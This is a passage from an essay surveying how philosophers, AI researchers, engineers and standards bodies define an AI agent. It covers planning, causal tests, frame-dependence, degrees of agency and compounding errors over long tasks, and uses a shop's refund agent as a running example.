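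Michael Bratman, a philosopher whose work Ferrero summarises, explains more unified human activities by people's intentions about the future. These intentions form part of partial plans, whose details people fill in later. A builder who decides on Monday to lay the foundations on Friday has settled that question and can turn to ordering the concrete. Such intentions are normally stable, and a rational person keeps them consistent with one another and with the means to carry them out.

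Ferrero argues that a continuous mind would not be enough to keep the builder at work until the house was finished, because psychological continuity is compatible with any amount of change over a long enough period. He discusses Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who is a socialist but expects his ideals to be very different in old age. An unbroken chain of mental states connects his younger and older selves, yet the young man can't count on his older self to continue his projects. He could try to force his older self to cooperate, but this would be a form of manipulation.

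The later self must share the earlier self's practical standpoint, roughly the commitments that determine what counts as his own choice. Ferrero calls this temporal identification. Reminding the old nobleman that he is the same person does no good, because he is continuous with the young socialist whatever he decides. But whether they form one integrated agent depends partly on whether he still endorses the young socialist's standpoint.

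This standard is openly based on human beings. Ferrero still counts the pigeon as an agent, of the kind he calls "simple continuous", so his account distinguishes between kinds of agency and doesn't show that a feedback loop falls short of agency altogether. A critic of the temporal view could add that only planners are agents, but would then have to exclude the pigeon. Planning doesn't have to be biological either. Ferrero mentions IRMA, a design for AI planners that includes future-directed intentions modelled on Bratman's theory. Researchers can use it to compare stubborn, opportunistic and capricious ways of revising intentions.

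### A plan in a file

Suppose the refund agent starts by writing a plan in a file: establish the fault, check the rules, pay the refund, confirm by email that the money has arrived, and close the case. It reads the file at every step and revises it when it finds that the customer's card is closed. Whether this counts as planning depends on how the file affects the agent's actions.

According to Ferrero, plans lay out the steps of an activity, settle questions, and save people from deliberating about them again. They also guide later conduct, sustain the activity, and help people resist temptation. A file can lay out the steps by itself, but the rest depends on the agent's policy. If the agent reads the plan but then only reacts to the customer's latest message, the file is just more text in the history, and the agent is behaving like the pigeon.

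An evaluator could test whether the agent's refund is a unified activity by interfering with it. She could change an arbitrary detail, such as having the agent confirm by text message instead of email, and see whether the later step changes too. She could have the customer press for payment before the agent has checked the rules, and see whether it keeps to the plan. If the card turns out to be closed, a good planner should revise only the payment and whatever depends on it. If the agent did all this reliably, it would be hard to deny that its refund was unified.

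It is less clear that a unified agent would be behind it. Ferrero imagines agents that exist only for a moment but can make plans and leave them for later agents to follow. Successive calls to a stateless model are rather like this, although Ferrero's earlier agents have no guarantee that the later ones will cooperate, while the refund agent's scaffold makes cooperation likely by putting the plan and the instructions into every input. This looks more like separate agents handing on a plan in a well-organised way than temporal identification.

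A defender could reply, following Ferrero, that people also identify with their earlier selves mostly by default and without reflection. But people can stop and ask whether a project is still theirs, and an agent that revises its steps but never its aim gives no sign of being able to do this. The difference hardly matters for a refund, which may take only an hour, because Ferrero allows for agents whose integration extends no further than a single day. It would matter more in a project lasting months if the company replaced the model halfway through and kept the file. The new model might follow the plan perfectly, but keeping the file wouldn't show that the same agent was still carrying it out.

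## The view that action over time is not required

Some researchers, many of them at the AI company DeepMind, define agency by whether a choice depends on its consequences, instead of by how one action leads to the next. A builder's choice depends on its consequences when he lays the foundations first because otherwise the house would fall down. This dependence doesn't seem to require a long activity. Someone who grabs a child to stop her running into traffic acts only once, but does so for a reason and is clearly an agent. If the researchers are right, a single answer could be the work of an agent.

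### Predicting a system from its goal

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between several ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. One who takes the intentional stance treats the thing "as if it were a rational agent" and predicts that it will do whatever best serves its supposed desires. The intentional stance doesn't help much with a falling stone, because anyone who said that the stone wanted to reach the ground would still have to explain why it fell in a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. It usually works better with an animal.

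Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. The observer sees only a system's inputs and outputs, and compares two kinds of description. A "device" description is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An "agent" description is a goal, together with the assumption that the system mostly takes the best action for reaching it. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

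Here M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions together assign to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps came out as a device. One that went straight to the magenta balloon came out as an agent, at odds of nearly a thousand to one. Another took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but still came out as an agent because that balloon was so hard to reach. When a triangle turned at every wall, the simple rule predicted its path better than a goal of avoiding walls did.

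This definition does not require a memory or a plan. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a network that can pick a strong move from the current position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. Orseau and colleagues conclude that an entirely reactive system can strongly invite the intentional stance. The same could be true of the model that answers the employee's query about the kettle. "It is trying to give a helpful answer" predicts the reply much better than anything she could work out from the model's internal numbers.

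Time still matters as evidence. The formulas for the grid imply that a single move can raise the probability that the system is an agent from one half to at most two thirds, because many simple rules would have produced the same move. An observer therefore needs a fairly long record to recognise an agent, but it doesn't follow that the system had to act for a long time to be one.

### Changing what an action does

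A method that considers only what a system actually does can also mistake an object for an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Its behaviour is ideal for stopping the water, so the method may classify it as an agent with that goal. The paper proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock does not qualify because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

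Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It makes one decision, D, to go left or right. There is ice on the floor, so its final position, X, matches its decision with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility, U, is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The causal graph is:

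D → X → U

If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by ending up on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If it goes left, its chance is 0.30, so it should go right.

If an experimenter changes the link from D to X by setting p = 0.25, the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way. The mouse then has a 0.30 chance of reaching the cheese by going right and a 0.70 chance by going left. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice should switch to going left. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would have done equally well before the change, but it will keep going right, so the experimenter can now tell the two apart.

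She can also test what the mouse wants. If she makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants cheese should stop adjusting to the ice, whereas one that simply liked the right-hand square would keep adjusting. She can also cut the link between the mouse's decision and its position. If the mouse still changed its decision whenever the cheese moved, it would not be doing so because of the consequences, since its decision would no longer have any.

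Kenton and colleagues build these experiments into an algorithm that identifies which variables are decisions and which are utilities. They prove that it recovers the correct graph, assuming, among other things, that agents always choose the best available option and know about the experimenter's changes. Another assumption is that no two agents share a utility. If a person and a helpful robot want exactly the same thing, the algorithm treats them as a single agent. This is a serious limitation for anyone who thinks agency depends on relations between separate parties.

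### How the mouse finds out about the ice

The mouse moves only once in this example, but it has to know that the ice has changed. Kenton and colleagues suggest that it could learn this from repeated trials. The experimenter would keep the new ice in place and repeatedly return the mouse to the middle until its habits settled. She would then observe many more rounds to establish its new policy, though strictly speaking she would need infinitely many.

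An appendix to *Discovering Agents* shows how a graph with one decision can come from a repeated game in which a learner picks one of several options and receives a reward. Kenton and colleagues draw two rounds, and the learner's policy in round two depends on its choice and reward in round one. They then remove round one's choice and reward from the graph and merge the two copies of everything else. The merged graph has a single decision and an arrow showing that the policy depends on how rewards work. It no longer shows time, but the arrow is there only because the learner had an earlier round to learn from.

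Experience isn't the only way to learn about consequences, so the need to learn about them doesn't establish the temporal view. Kenton and colleagues note that one can tell a person what has changed. A shopkeeper who hears that the till now adds discounts instead of subtracting them can adjust at the next sale. The causal test seems to require only that experience, instruction or a designer has fitted the policy to its consequences before the choice. Franklin and Graesser require much more, because their feedback must happen while the system is running.

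### A trained model that answers once

Franklin and Graesser counted the thermostat as an agent. By the causal test, a thermostat alone is not one, because it would keep switching the heater on whenever the room was cold, even if the heater started to cool the room. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

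They say the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards. The policy is usually fixed after training, so it generally isn't an agent, but the training process is. The model that answers the kettle query also did most of its learning before the employee used it. By the same reasoning, the model alone would generally fail the test, but the model together with its training would pass.

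If so, the goal that the test reveals is the one that shaped the training. Suppose the developers rewarded answers that human raters liked. If the raters had preferred blunt refusals, training would have produced a model that refused bluntly, whether or not customers got their money. To learn what the model's answers are fitted to, an evaluator would have to ask about the raters as well as the shop.

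Agency can matter even when a system makes only one decision about each person. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content by predicting what a user will click. If its predictions come from past users' clicks, they may reflect how recommendations changed those users' opinions. In that case, the system would have made different recommendations if people's opinions had responded differently. Kenton and colleagues say one can interpret this as influencing people in a goal-directed way. An evaluator who looked for agency only in long interactions would miss this case.

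Language models are a harder case because people can teach them some things in the prompt, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective*. Suppose the employee asks the model to answer "yes" or "no" to the refund, and adds that a software fault is sending every "yes" to the queue for rejected claims. The reply is D, the queue is X, and whether the customer gets her refund is U. A model that aims to get her the refund should now answer "no".

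It is debatable whether this model has adapted its policy. If a policy is a rule that maps whole inputs to outputs, the rule hasn't changed, because it would always have given "no" for this input. But one could say the same about the shopkeeper, whose way of responding to news about the till may have been fixed for years. If telling a person about new consequences is a fair way to test her, it should be a fair way to test a model, and on this reading a model can pass the test by answering a single query.

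The evaluator should also check that the model is responding to the consequences of its answer and not just to the wording. She could ask again about the same faulty queue, but say that nobody will act on the reply. The fault then gives the model no reason to answer "no". If it still does, it is probably reacting to the mention of a fault.

The refund agent can discover a change that nobody has mentioned because it sees what happens to its payments, whereas a system answering a single query cannot. Acting over time therefore lets a system adapt to more kinds of change, but the causal test doesn't require it for adaptation.

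### Four choices behind a verdict

Whether the thermostat is an agent depends on whether its designers count as part of the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every verdict about agency depends on choices of this kind. They add adapting to inputs, as a separate fourth condition, to the boundary, source of action and goal that Barandiaran and colleagues require. Abel and colleagues claim that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice that the system itself does not settle, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

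The choice of boundary is the easiest to see. The boundary of a person using a stick may or may not include the stick, depending on what she is doing with it. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could include its whole neural network or only the last few layers. The choice affects the mathematics, since the program's best policy can change with the boundary.

Abel and colleagues rely on the work of Kenton and colleagues to identify the source of action. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm's results depend on which variables the modeller includes. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler that then breaks. In a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, he no longer has any agency, although he may still be able to walk around the garden.

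Goals are a problem for defining agents because every system behaves as if it had some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C behaves as if that were its goal. An observer could also suppose that a system gets the same reward whatever it does. All behaviour would then be equally good, so no evidence could count against her hypothesis. To exclude such goals, she needs a further principle, such as preferring simple explanations or, as Dennett suggests, useful ones.

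Adaptation raises the same difficulty as the faulty queue. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change. Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of a reference frame and a proof of the main claim to later work.

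### The refund agent in different frames

Suppose the shop's payment provider changes its software, without telling anyone, so that a request to pay a customer £40 instead takes £40 from the customer's card. Whether the refund assistant adapts depends on what one counts as part of it and how long one watches.

| Inside the boundary | Period | Does it adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | One call | No. It requests the same payment as before. |
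| The model and its scaffold | One refund | Yes, if it checks the payment. It sees the charge and corrects it. |
| The model and its scaffold, which discards the history after each task | A month of refunds | No. It charges each new customer before correcting the mistake. |
| The model, its scaffold and the shop's engineers | The same month | Yes, if the engineers notice the corrections and repair the payment tool. |

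Extending the period from one refund to a month changes the answer from yes to no. A longer period helps only a system that carries something over from one task to the next. If the scaffold kept a note about the payment tool, the third answer would be yes as well.

A model that answers a single query can also count as part of an agent if the boundary is drawn to include the person using the model, just as a stick can be included with the person using it. The employee asks the model about the kettle, pays the refund herself, sees the charge and corrects it. Together, the employee and the model adapt to the change, even though the model never learns of it.

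### Whether the verdict must depend on the observer

Those who want a definition that doesn't vary with the observer can reply that a verdict can depend on the frame of reference and still be a matter of fact. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and observers who correctly measure the same one will agree. All four answers in the table can be true at once because they answer different questions. The observer chooses only the question, not the answer, and she can have a good reason for her choice. For example, an evaluator should look at one refund if she wants to know whether today's customer will get her money, but at the month if she is worried about next month's customers.

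*Discovering Agents* has an example that supports this reply. Someone draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a maker builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or incorrect. When the graph includes all three variables, the algorithm labels the blueprint as the decision, but if the modeller leaves the blueprint out, it labels the thermometer instead. Kenton and colleagues say this is not a contradiction, because "thermometer" plays a different role in the two graphs. In both graphs, somebody chose something in order to get correct readings.

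The reply works less well for goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a formal measure that develops Dennett's idea. By this measure, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that its choices can be predicted by assuming it is pursuing that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective, because it shows only how well a formal model fits the system. One of their objections is that goals can always be more or less specific. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, the refund agent may be trying to get the customer her money, to satisfy her or to close the case, and all three goals predict roughly the same six steps.

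Experiments can narrow this down. The evaluator could set up a case in which the customer would be satisfied with a voucher but is entitled to cash under the rules, and see which the agent gives her. But the evaluator can only test the goals she has thought of, and further versions of each will always remain untested. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the calculations become intractable once agents influence each other. If one mouse sees another turn away from the cheese, the first mouse has to work out whether the other is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. A refund agent faces much the same problem with a customer who may be lying about her kettle.

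Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, reject accounts that define agency from an external observer's standpoint, and they count Kenton and colleagues' account among these. They object that predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires doesn't explain what causes it, and that whether a system counts as an agent may depend on the level of agency the observer assumes. They want a mechanism by which a system starts an action itself. In their model, states such as beliefs and desires change according to their own laws, which the laws governing the system's parts don't determine. Feedback control then brings the parts into line with these states. Whether a system has this mechanism would not depend on who observes it.

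This is the right kind of answer for someone who wants agency to be a fact about the system. But Ohmura and colleagues take the distinction between the system and its environment as given, and set aside how a system could draw that boundary itself. Even if their account of the mechanism is correct, someone still has to decide whether to look for that mechanism in the model, in the model with its scaffold, or in the whole shop.

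Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, takes a position in between. Tsiokos treats agency as relative to a boundary, a choice of variables and a period of time, but an observer who has chosen these can still get the answer wrong. Tsiokos measures a system's control, in bits, by how much its possible actions change later outcomes, so a free choice between two distinguishable outcomes counts as one bit. In a small simulated world, one feature had no effect on control measured over a single step but increased it over two or more. In another test, an outside schedule determined what happened. A modeller who mistook the schedule for the system's own choice would measure one bit of control, but the correct model gives zero.

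The same mistake is easy to make with the refund agent. Suppose the shop's accounting software closes every case at six o'clock, and an evaluator credits the agent with closing them. She could find out by switching the agent off for an afternoon and checking whether the cases still close at six.

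## The view that systems are agents by degree

Under most of the accounts so far, a system either is or is not an agent once an observer has settled what she is looking at. Many researchers who write about AI policy and evaluation prefer to ask how much of an agent a system is. One reason is that the clear cases are far apart. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who holds that a model prompted once is clearly not an agent and that a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps clearly is, with a "gray zone" between them. Another reason is that economists, psychologists and sociologists define agency differently but may still agree on what would give a system more of it.

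### Which factors involve time

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination. Underspecification is the extent to which the system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the extent to which its actions affect the world without a human in between. Goal-directedness is the extent to which it acts as if it were designed to achieve a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning is the extent to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or makes predictions about the distant future.

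Of the four properties, only long-term planning concerns time, and even that doesn't always require action. A model that forecast ten years of kettle returns in a single answer would show some long-term planning. Directness of impact doesn't depend on duration, since a program can empty a bank account with one transfer. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses the same four properties to explain why agents pose distinct risks. Chatbots often cause harm through people who act on what they read, but an agent can cause harm directly.

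Chan and colleagues also deny that running for a long time is enough for agency. They describe many factory robots as autonomous but without agency, because the robots work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them. "Very little agency" would fit their approach better, since they avoid a binary definition.

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues see "no clear line" between agents and systems like GPT-4. They break "agenticness" into four components: the complexity of the goal, the complexity of the environment, adaptability to the unexpected, and independent execution, which means succeeding with little human supervision. They list long time horizons only as one example of a complex environment, alongside external tools and several stakeholders. Yet the paper begins by describing agentic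 systems as pursuing goals "over an extended period of time", so it isn't clear whether they regard duration as a requirement or as one contributing factor.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) sort the factors in existing definitions into three clusters, without offering a definition of their own. The first covers the environment and goals, including long horizons, unexpected changes and multiple stakeholders. The second covers how users instruct and supervise the system. The third covers design, including tool use, planning and whether a language model directs the flow of the program. Long horizons clearly concern time, and planning usually does, but supervision doesn't.

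Suppose the shop requires an employee to approve each refund, and then drops the rule. The agent still asks about the fault, pays the refund and checks the payment, and these actions depend on one another as before. Yet on all three accounts it has become more agentic, because it can now pay customers without human approval. If that is right, the way a system's actions connect over time explains only part of what makes it an agent. The relational half of the view explains the change better, since the employee is no longer part of the exchange, but the agent now has fewer relations than before.

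None of these accounts weights its factors, so some comparisons are impossible. A second system might spend a month planning a new branch of the shop, while the owner approves everything it does. It would plan further ahead than the refund agent but affect the world less directly. Chan and colleagues claim only that a system with more of the characteristics has more agency, so their account cannot rank these two.

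### Bent's requirements and dimensions

Bent combines a dividing line with a scale. A system must meet three requirements before she calls it an agent:

- It can change its environment in meaningful and lasting ways that others can observe.
- It pursues goals that adapt to the environment, through planning and action over several steps.
- It maintains and updates some representation of the state of its environment, which persists between interactions and influences its decisions.

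The employee's single query about the kettle fails all three. Bent argues that simple chatbots do too, because they only react to what users type and keep no lasting state.

Bent says that stateless systems aren't agents. But every call to a language model is stateless, so if this requirement applied to the model itself, no system built on one could be an agent. Bent clearly thinks that some are, so the requirement must apply to the whole system, including the scaffold. She treats models with tools as an edge case and says that whether they are agents depends on how engineers have built the particular system.

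The meaning of "between interactions" is less clear. If a refund agent's scaffold discards the history after each task, the agent has a record of the first payment when it makes a second in the same task, but has no record of either when the next customer writes. It passes if an interaction is one exchange with a customer or a tool, but fails if an interaction is a whole task. The first reading is probably right, because the lowest level of memory on Bent's scale is only short-term.

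Bent rates systems that meet the requirements as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions. Four of these are environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, learning and adaptation, and autonomy. The fifth, which Bent adds to the scheme of Shavit and colleagues, is temporal coherence, the ability to operate consistently over time by keeping track of the current state and remembering earlier ones. The system must keep updating what it remembers and use it when acting, so a large store of facts isn't enough. A smart home system that remembers recent temperature preferences is at the threshold level. At the advanced level, Bent imagines an automated scientist that recalls an approach that failed months ago, connects it with a recent success and designs a new experiment.

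She separates temporal coherence from the other dimensions because a system can remember a lot without doing anything complicated. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner stores maps and a record of past cleaning, so she puts it at the intermediate level for temporal coherence, but only at the threshold for its goals and its interaction with its surroundings.

The table places three systems on Bent's scale. The assistant remembers its user's preferences, manages their calendar and makes calls for them. Bent assigned its levels herself and describes them as purely illustrative. The last column applies her descriptions to a coding agent that edits files, runs tests and responds to errors. She doesn't assess a coding agent herself, so the levels in that column are at least as tentative.

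| Dimension | Bare chatbot | Assistant with memory | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Not an agent | Intermediate | Intermediate to advanced |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Not an agent | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Temporal coherence | Not an agent | Intermediate | Threshold, or intermediate if it keeps notes between jobs |
| Learning and adaptation | Not an agent | Threshold | Threshold at most |
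| Autonomy | Not an agent | Intermediate | Intermediate |

The coding agent may be able to do more to its environment than the assistant can, but remember less. Dias Ferreira gives each system a single percentage, which hides such differences. The two authors also disagree about the chatbot, which Dias Ferreira scored just below the assistant and Bent excludes from the scale.

Bent doesn't apply her requirements quite consistently. She excludes traditional expert systems, which answer questions from rules that programmers wrote in advance, partly because they can't learn. But learning isn't one of her three requirements, and she accepts the vacuum cleaner as an agent although it can't learn either. She could still exclude expert systems without this reason, because they only answer questions and don't act on their environment.

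### Who decides the next step

Engineers who build these systems often use a simpler criterion. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, where prewritten code sets the order of operations, from agents, where the model directs its own process and tool use. In *What is an AI agent?*, written for LangChain, which sells software for building agents, Ou (2026) defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow, meaning which operation runs next.

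Ou treats this control as a matter of degree, and asks who decides the output of each step, which step comes next, and what steps are available. Her six levels, in ascending order, are hand-written code, a single model call, a chain of calls, a router, a state machine, and a fully autonomous agent. She puts Voyager, a system that learned skills in the game Minecraft and reused them in later runs, at the top level.

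A system can run for a long time without this kind of control. Suppose the shop's software processes complaints every night for a year. One call to a model summarises the day's messages, another merges the summary into the previous night's report, and the code saves the new report for the following night. Each output shapes a later input and the program keeps running, so it seems to pass both of Franklin and Graesser's tests. But the model's output never determines which step comes next, so Anthropic would call the system a workflow, and it would count as a chain on Ou's scale.

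A model can direct its own work even in a brief task. Suppose a customer asks where her kettle is. The model looks up the order, finds that the shop sent it in two parcels, checks the second courier as well, and replies. This takes a few seconds, but the system is an agent by Anthropic's definition because the model decided which look-ups to make and when to stop.

Feedback isn't enough to make a system an agent either. In one pattern that Anthropic describes, a model drafts a text, another call criticises it, and the first model revises it, perhaps several times. Anthropic still classes this as a workflow rather than an agent.

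The criterion depends modestly on time, because a model can choose the next step only if there is one, and it needs the result of the last step to choose well. Anthropic says that agents must get "ground truth" from their environment at each step, such as the result of a tool call. The engineers' definition therefore keeps much of the temporal view and adds a condition about what controls the sequence of steps. This condition makes the definition better at separating the refund agent from the nightly report.

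This view has drawbacks, though. Ou's definition mentions language models, so a program that learned to play chess against itself doesn't count as an agent under it, however well it plays. Bent complains that definitions of this kind overlook much of the research on agents. Anthropic and Ou also classify routers differently. If a model sorts a message into "refunds" or "technical support" and code does the rest, Anthropic calls the system a workflow, while Ou puts it at the low end of the agentic range. Thinking in degrees seems to help here, since both can agree that the model made only one choice.

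### What official definitions require

Standards bodies have mostly left duration out of their definitions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022, corrected December 2025) defines an AI agent as an automated entity that "senses and responds to its environment" and acts to achieve its goals, which would probably include a thermostat. The definition doesn't specify how long the entity must act or require that its actions affect what it senses later.

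The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* in February 2026. According to its summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, AI agents perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy and adapt "to changing inputs and contexts". This comes close to requiring feedback, although inputs can change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Duration appears only in the definition of "agentic AI", which generally refers to several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives "over extended periods". A refund agent working alone would not be agentic AI in this sense, even if it ran for a year. The OECD also considers interaction with people, institutions and other agents essential to agentic AI, which gives some official support to the relational half of Zhang and colleagues' view.

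PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account, reports that all 18 sources the OECD reviewed mention objectives and outputs, and that many, but not all, mention adaptiveness. The OECD sorted the sources' definitions by the elements of its existing definition of an AI system. Those elements don't include duration, so the count doesn't show how many sources require duration.

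In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) survey eleven legal and policy frameworks and find no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI. Of these, the description by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, is closest to defining agents by their behaviour over time. It includes persistent memory and the ability to correct errors, though the Supervisor uses "agentic AI" only for a system that coordinates several agents. The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents and covers them as AI systems with "varying levels of autonomy".

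### Whether a spectrum avoids the question

Osmond and Jego object to that phrase. They see autonomy as a change of structure, from one pass through a model to a loop with tools, rather than a "level" or a slider. They argue that a very advanced model has no agency if it only writes text, while an older and smaller one is "highly agentic" if it runs in a loop and can write to a database. Regulators who talk about levels may therefore focus on the most capable models and neglect the software that lets a model act.

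They are right that improving a model doesn't give it access to the shop's bank account. But "highly agentic" describes a degree, and many of the controls they want regulators to examine also vary by degree. One refund agent might be allowed only to read orders, another to pay up to £40, and a third to pay any amount. All three run the same loop, so a regulator who knew only that they were agents would know very little about how to treat them.

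Those who favour dimensions can reply that policy doesn't need a total score. According to PPC Land, the OECD distinguishes four levels of autonomy in action: the system only recommends, acts once a human approves, acts unless a human intervenes, or acts entirely alone. A regulator could require human approval for any refund above £200 without deciding how agentic the system is overall, or how much weight each dimension should have. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly build "agentic profiles" from autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and argue that each dimension raises its own governance questions. The OECD suggests that future classifications could also include scale of impact.

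This reply seems to work for regulation, provided that regulators set sensible thresholds and can measure what they regulate. Osmond and Jego warn that if the law treats only the top two levels of a five-level scale as agentic, it creates a safe harbour for third-level systems, which can already use tools in a loop. Their warning is a good reason to lower the threshold, but not to abandon thresholds altogether.

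The harder problem is measuring temporal coherence. An inspector can check whether a system needs approval to make a payment by reading its settings and attempting one, but temporal coherence has no comparable test. Bent calls for quantitative measures to use alongside her qualitative levels. A limit on how long a task may run would be easy to check but easy to evade. A company could divide a month's work into thirty one-day tasks and have the system save a file at the end of each for use in the next.

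## Whether behaviour over time is more than a series of single answers

A company that can split a month's work into thirty one-day tasks could keep splitting it until each piece was a single step. Each step includes a call to a stateless model, just as the employee's single query about the kettle does. An agent's behaviour over time might then be just a series of single answers. If so, someone who knew how the model responds to every possible input would only need to know the agent's environment to predict what it would do.

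### The case for reduction

The argument uses the chain rule of probability, which gives the probability of a sequence of events by multiplying together the probability of each event given those before it. For a trajectory of n steps:

P(trajectory) = P(o₁) × π(a₁ | h₁) × P(o₂ | h₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × … × π(aₙ | hₙ)

The factors that contain π describe the agent, and the others describe its environment, including the customer and the bank. If two systems have the same policy on every history and work in the same environment, all the factors are equal, so each trajectory has the same probability for both. Neither system is then more likely than the other to drift from its goal, repeat a mistake or recover from one.

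An evaluator can also measure each π factor with single queries. Suppose 2% of the shop's customers have closed the card they paid with. The evaluator writes out a typical refund up to the point where the customer gives her new card number, and sends it to the model a few hundred times. In 10% of its responses, the model pays again without checking the first payment. Without watching the agent handle a refund, the evaluator can conclude that it will do this in about 0.2% of them.

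The argument is valid, but it assumes that the policy stays fixed, that the history includes everything that affects the next action, and that the evaluator knows what the policy would do after every possible history. The policy must also be that of the model and scaffold together.

The chain rule doesn't refute the temporal view, however. If n people each ask the model one unrelated question, the probability of the whole record is also a product:

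P(record) = P(o₁) × π(a₁ | o₁) × P(o₂) × π(a₂ | o₂) × … × P(oₙ) × π(aₙ | oₙ)

Each action in a trajectory becomes part of the history behind every later action and can change what the agent observes next, whereas answers to separate queries don't depend on earlier actions. In the temporal view, actions connect over time through this dependence. Reducing the trajectory to a series of single answers shows that the connection requires nothing extra inside the model, which is compatible with the temporal view.

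### Histories that the agent helped to create

Nobody can check a policy on every history, because there are too many. With ten possible observations and ten possible actions at each step, an agent could have any of 100 billion histories by the sixth step. Evaluators therefore test a sample of histories, which they usually choose or write themselves, whereas the histories an agent encounters in use depend partly on its own earlier actions.

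*Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026), a paper about training one model to imitate another, describes how this happens. If d(hₜ) is the probability that the agent reaches the history hₜ, then:

d(hₜ₊₁) = d(hₜ) × π(aₜ | hₜ) × P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

The policy therefore determines both how the agent responds to a history and how often it ends up with that history. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 1% of tidy cases and in 30% of cases that have already become confused. An evaluator whose sample contains 5% confused cases will measure an error rate of about 2.5%. If the agent tends to create confusion, so that 40% of its histories are confused, its actual error rate will be 12.6%, even though the model responds to each history in the same way in both calculations.

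Researchers have long known about this problem from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), after one mistake a program may meet situations completely unlike those in the expert's demonstrations. For example, a program that learned to drive from a careful driver may not have learned what to do when two wheels are on the verge.

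Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage in 2010, in a result that *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates. Suppose the task has H steps, each worth at most one point, and the program has a probability ε of departing from the expert's action at each step along the expert's route. Ignoring constant factors, the number of points it can expect to lose compared with the expert is at most:

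min{H, εH²}

The square appears because the program has H chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake could spoil all the remaining steps. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, εH² is 100, so the program might lose all 100 points. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be εH, or one point.

This is a worst case, and a program that can get back on track will lose much less. The 2010 paper also describes a remedy in which the program acts, the expert says what to do in the situations it reaches, and the program is trained on those answers. The expected number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. Similarly, an evaluator can measure the average error rate on histories that the agent itself reaches and multiply it by the number of steps, without squaring that number, to get the expected number of mistakes.

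### From one step to a hundred

Small error rates matter in long tasks because they can compound. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake makes the whole task fail, then it completes a task of t steps with probability pᵗ. For a task of 100 steps, that probability is about 37% if the model succeeds at 99% of steps, and about 90% if it succeeds at 99.9%.

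Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task that a model can complete with a given probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If every step must succeed and errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the task can be about 693 steps long. An improvement that looks trivial on a test of single answers therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. This doesn't count against the view that behaviour over time is just a series of single answers, since the task lengths can be calculated from single-answer scores.

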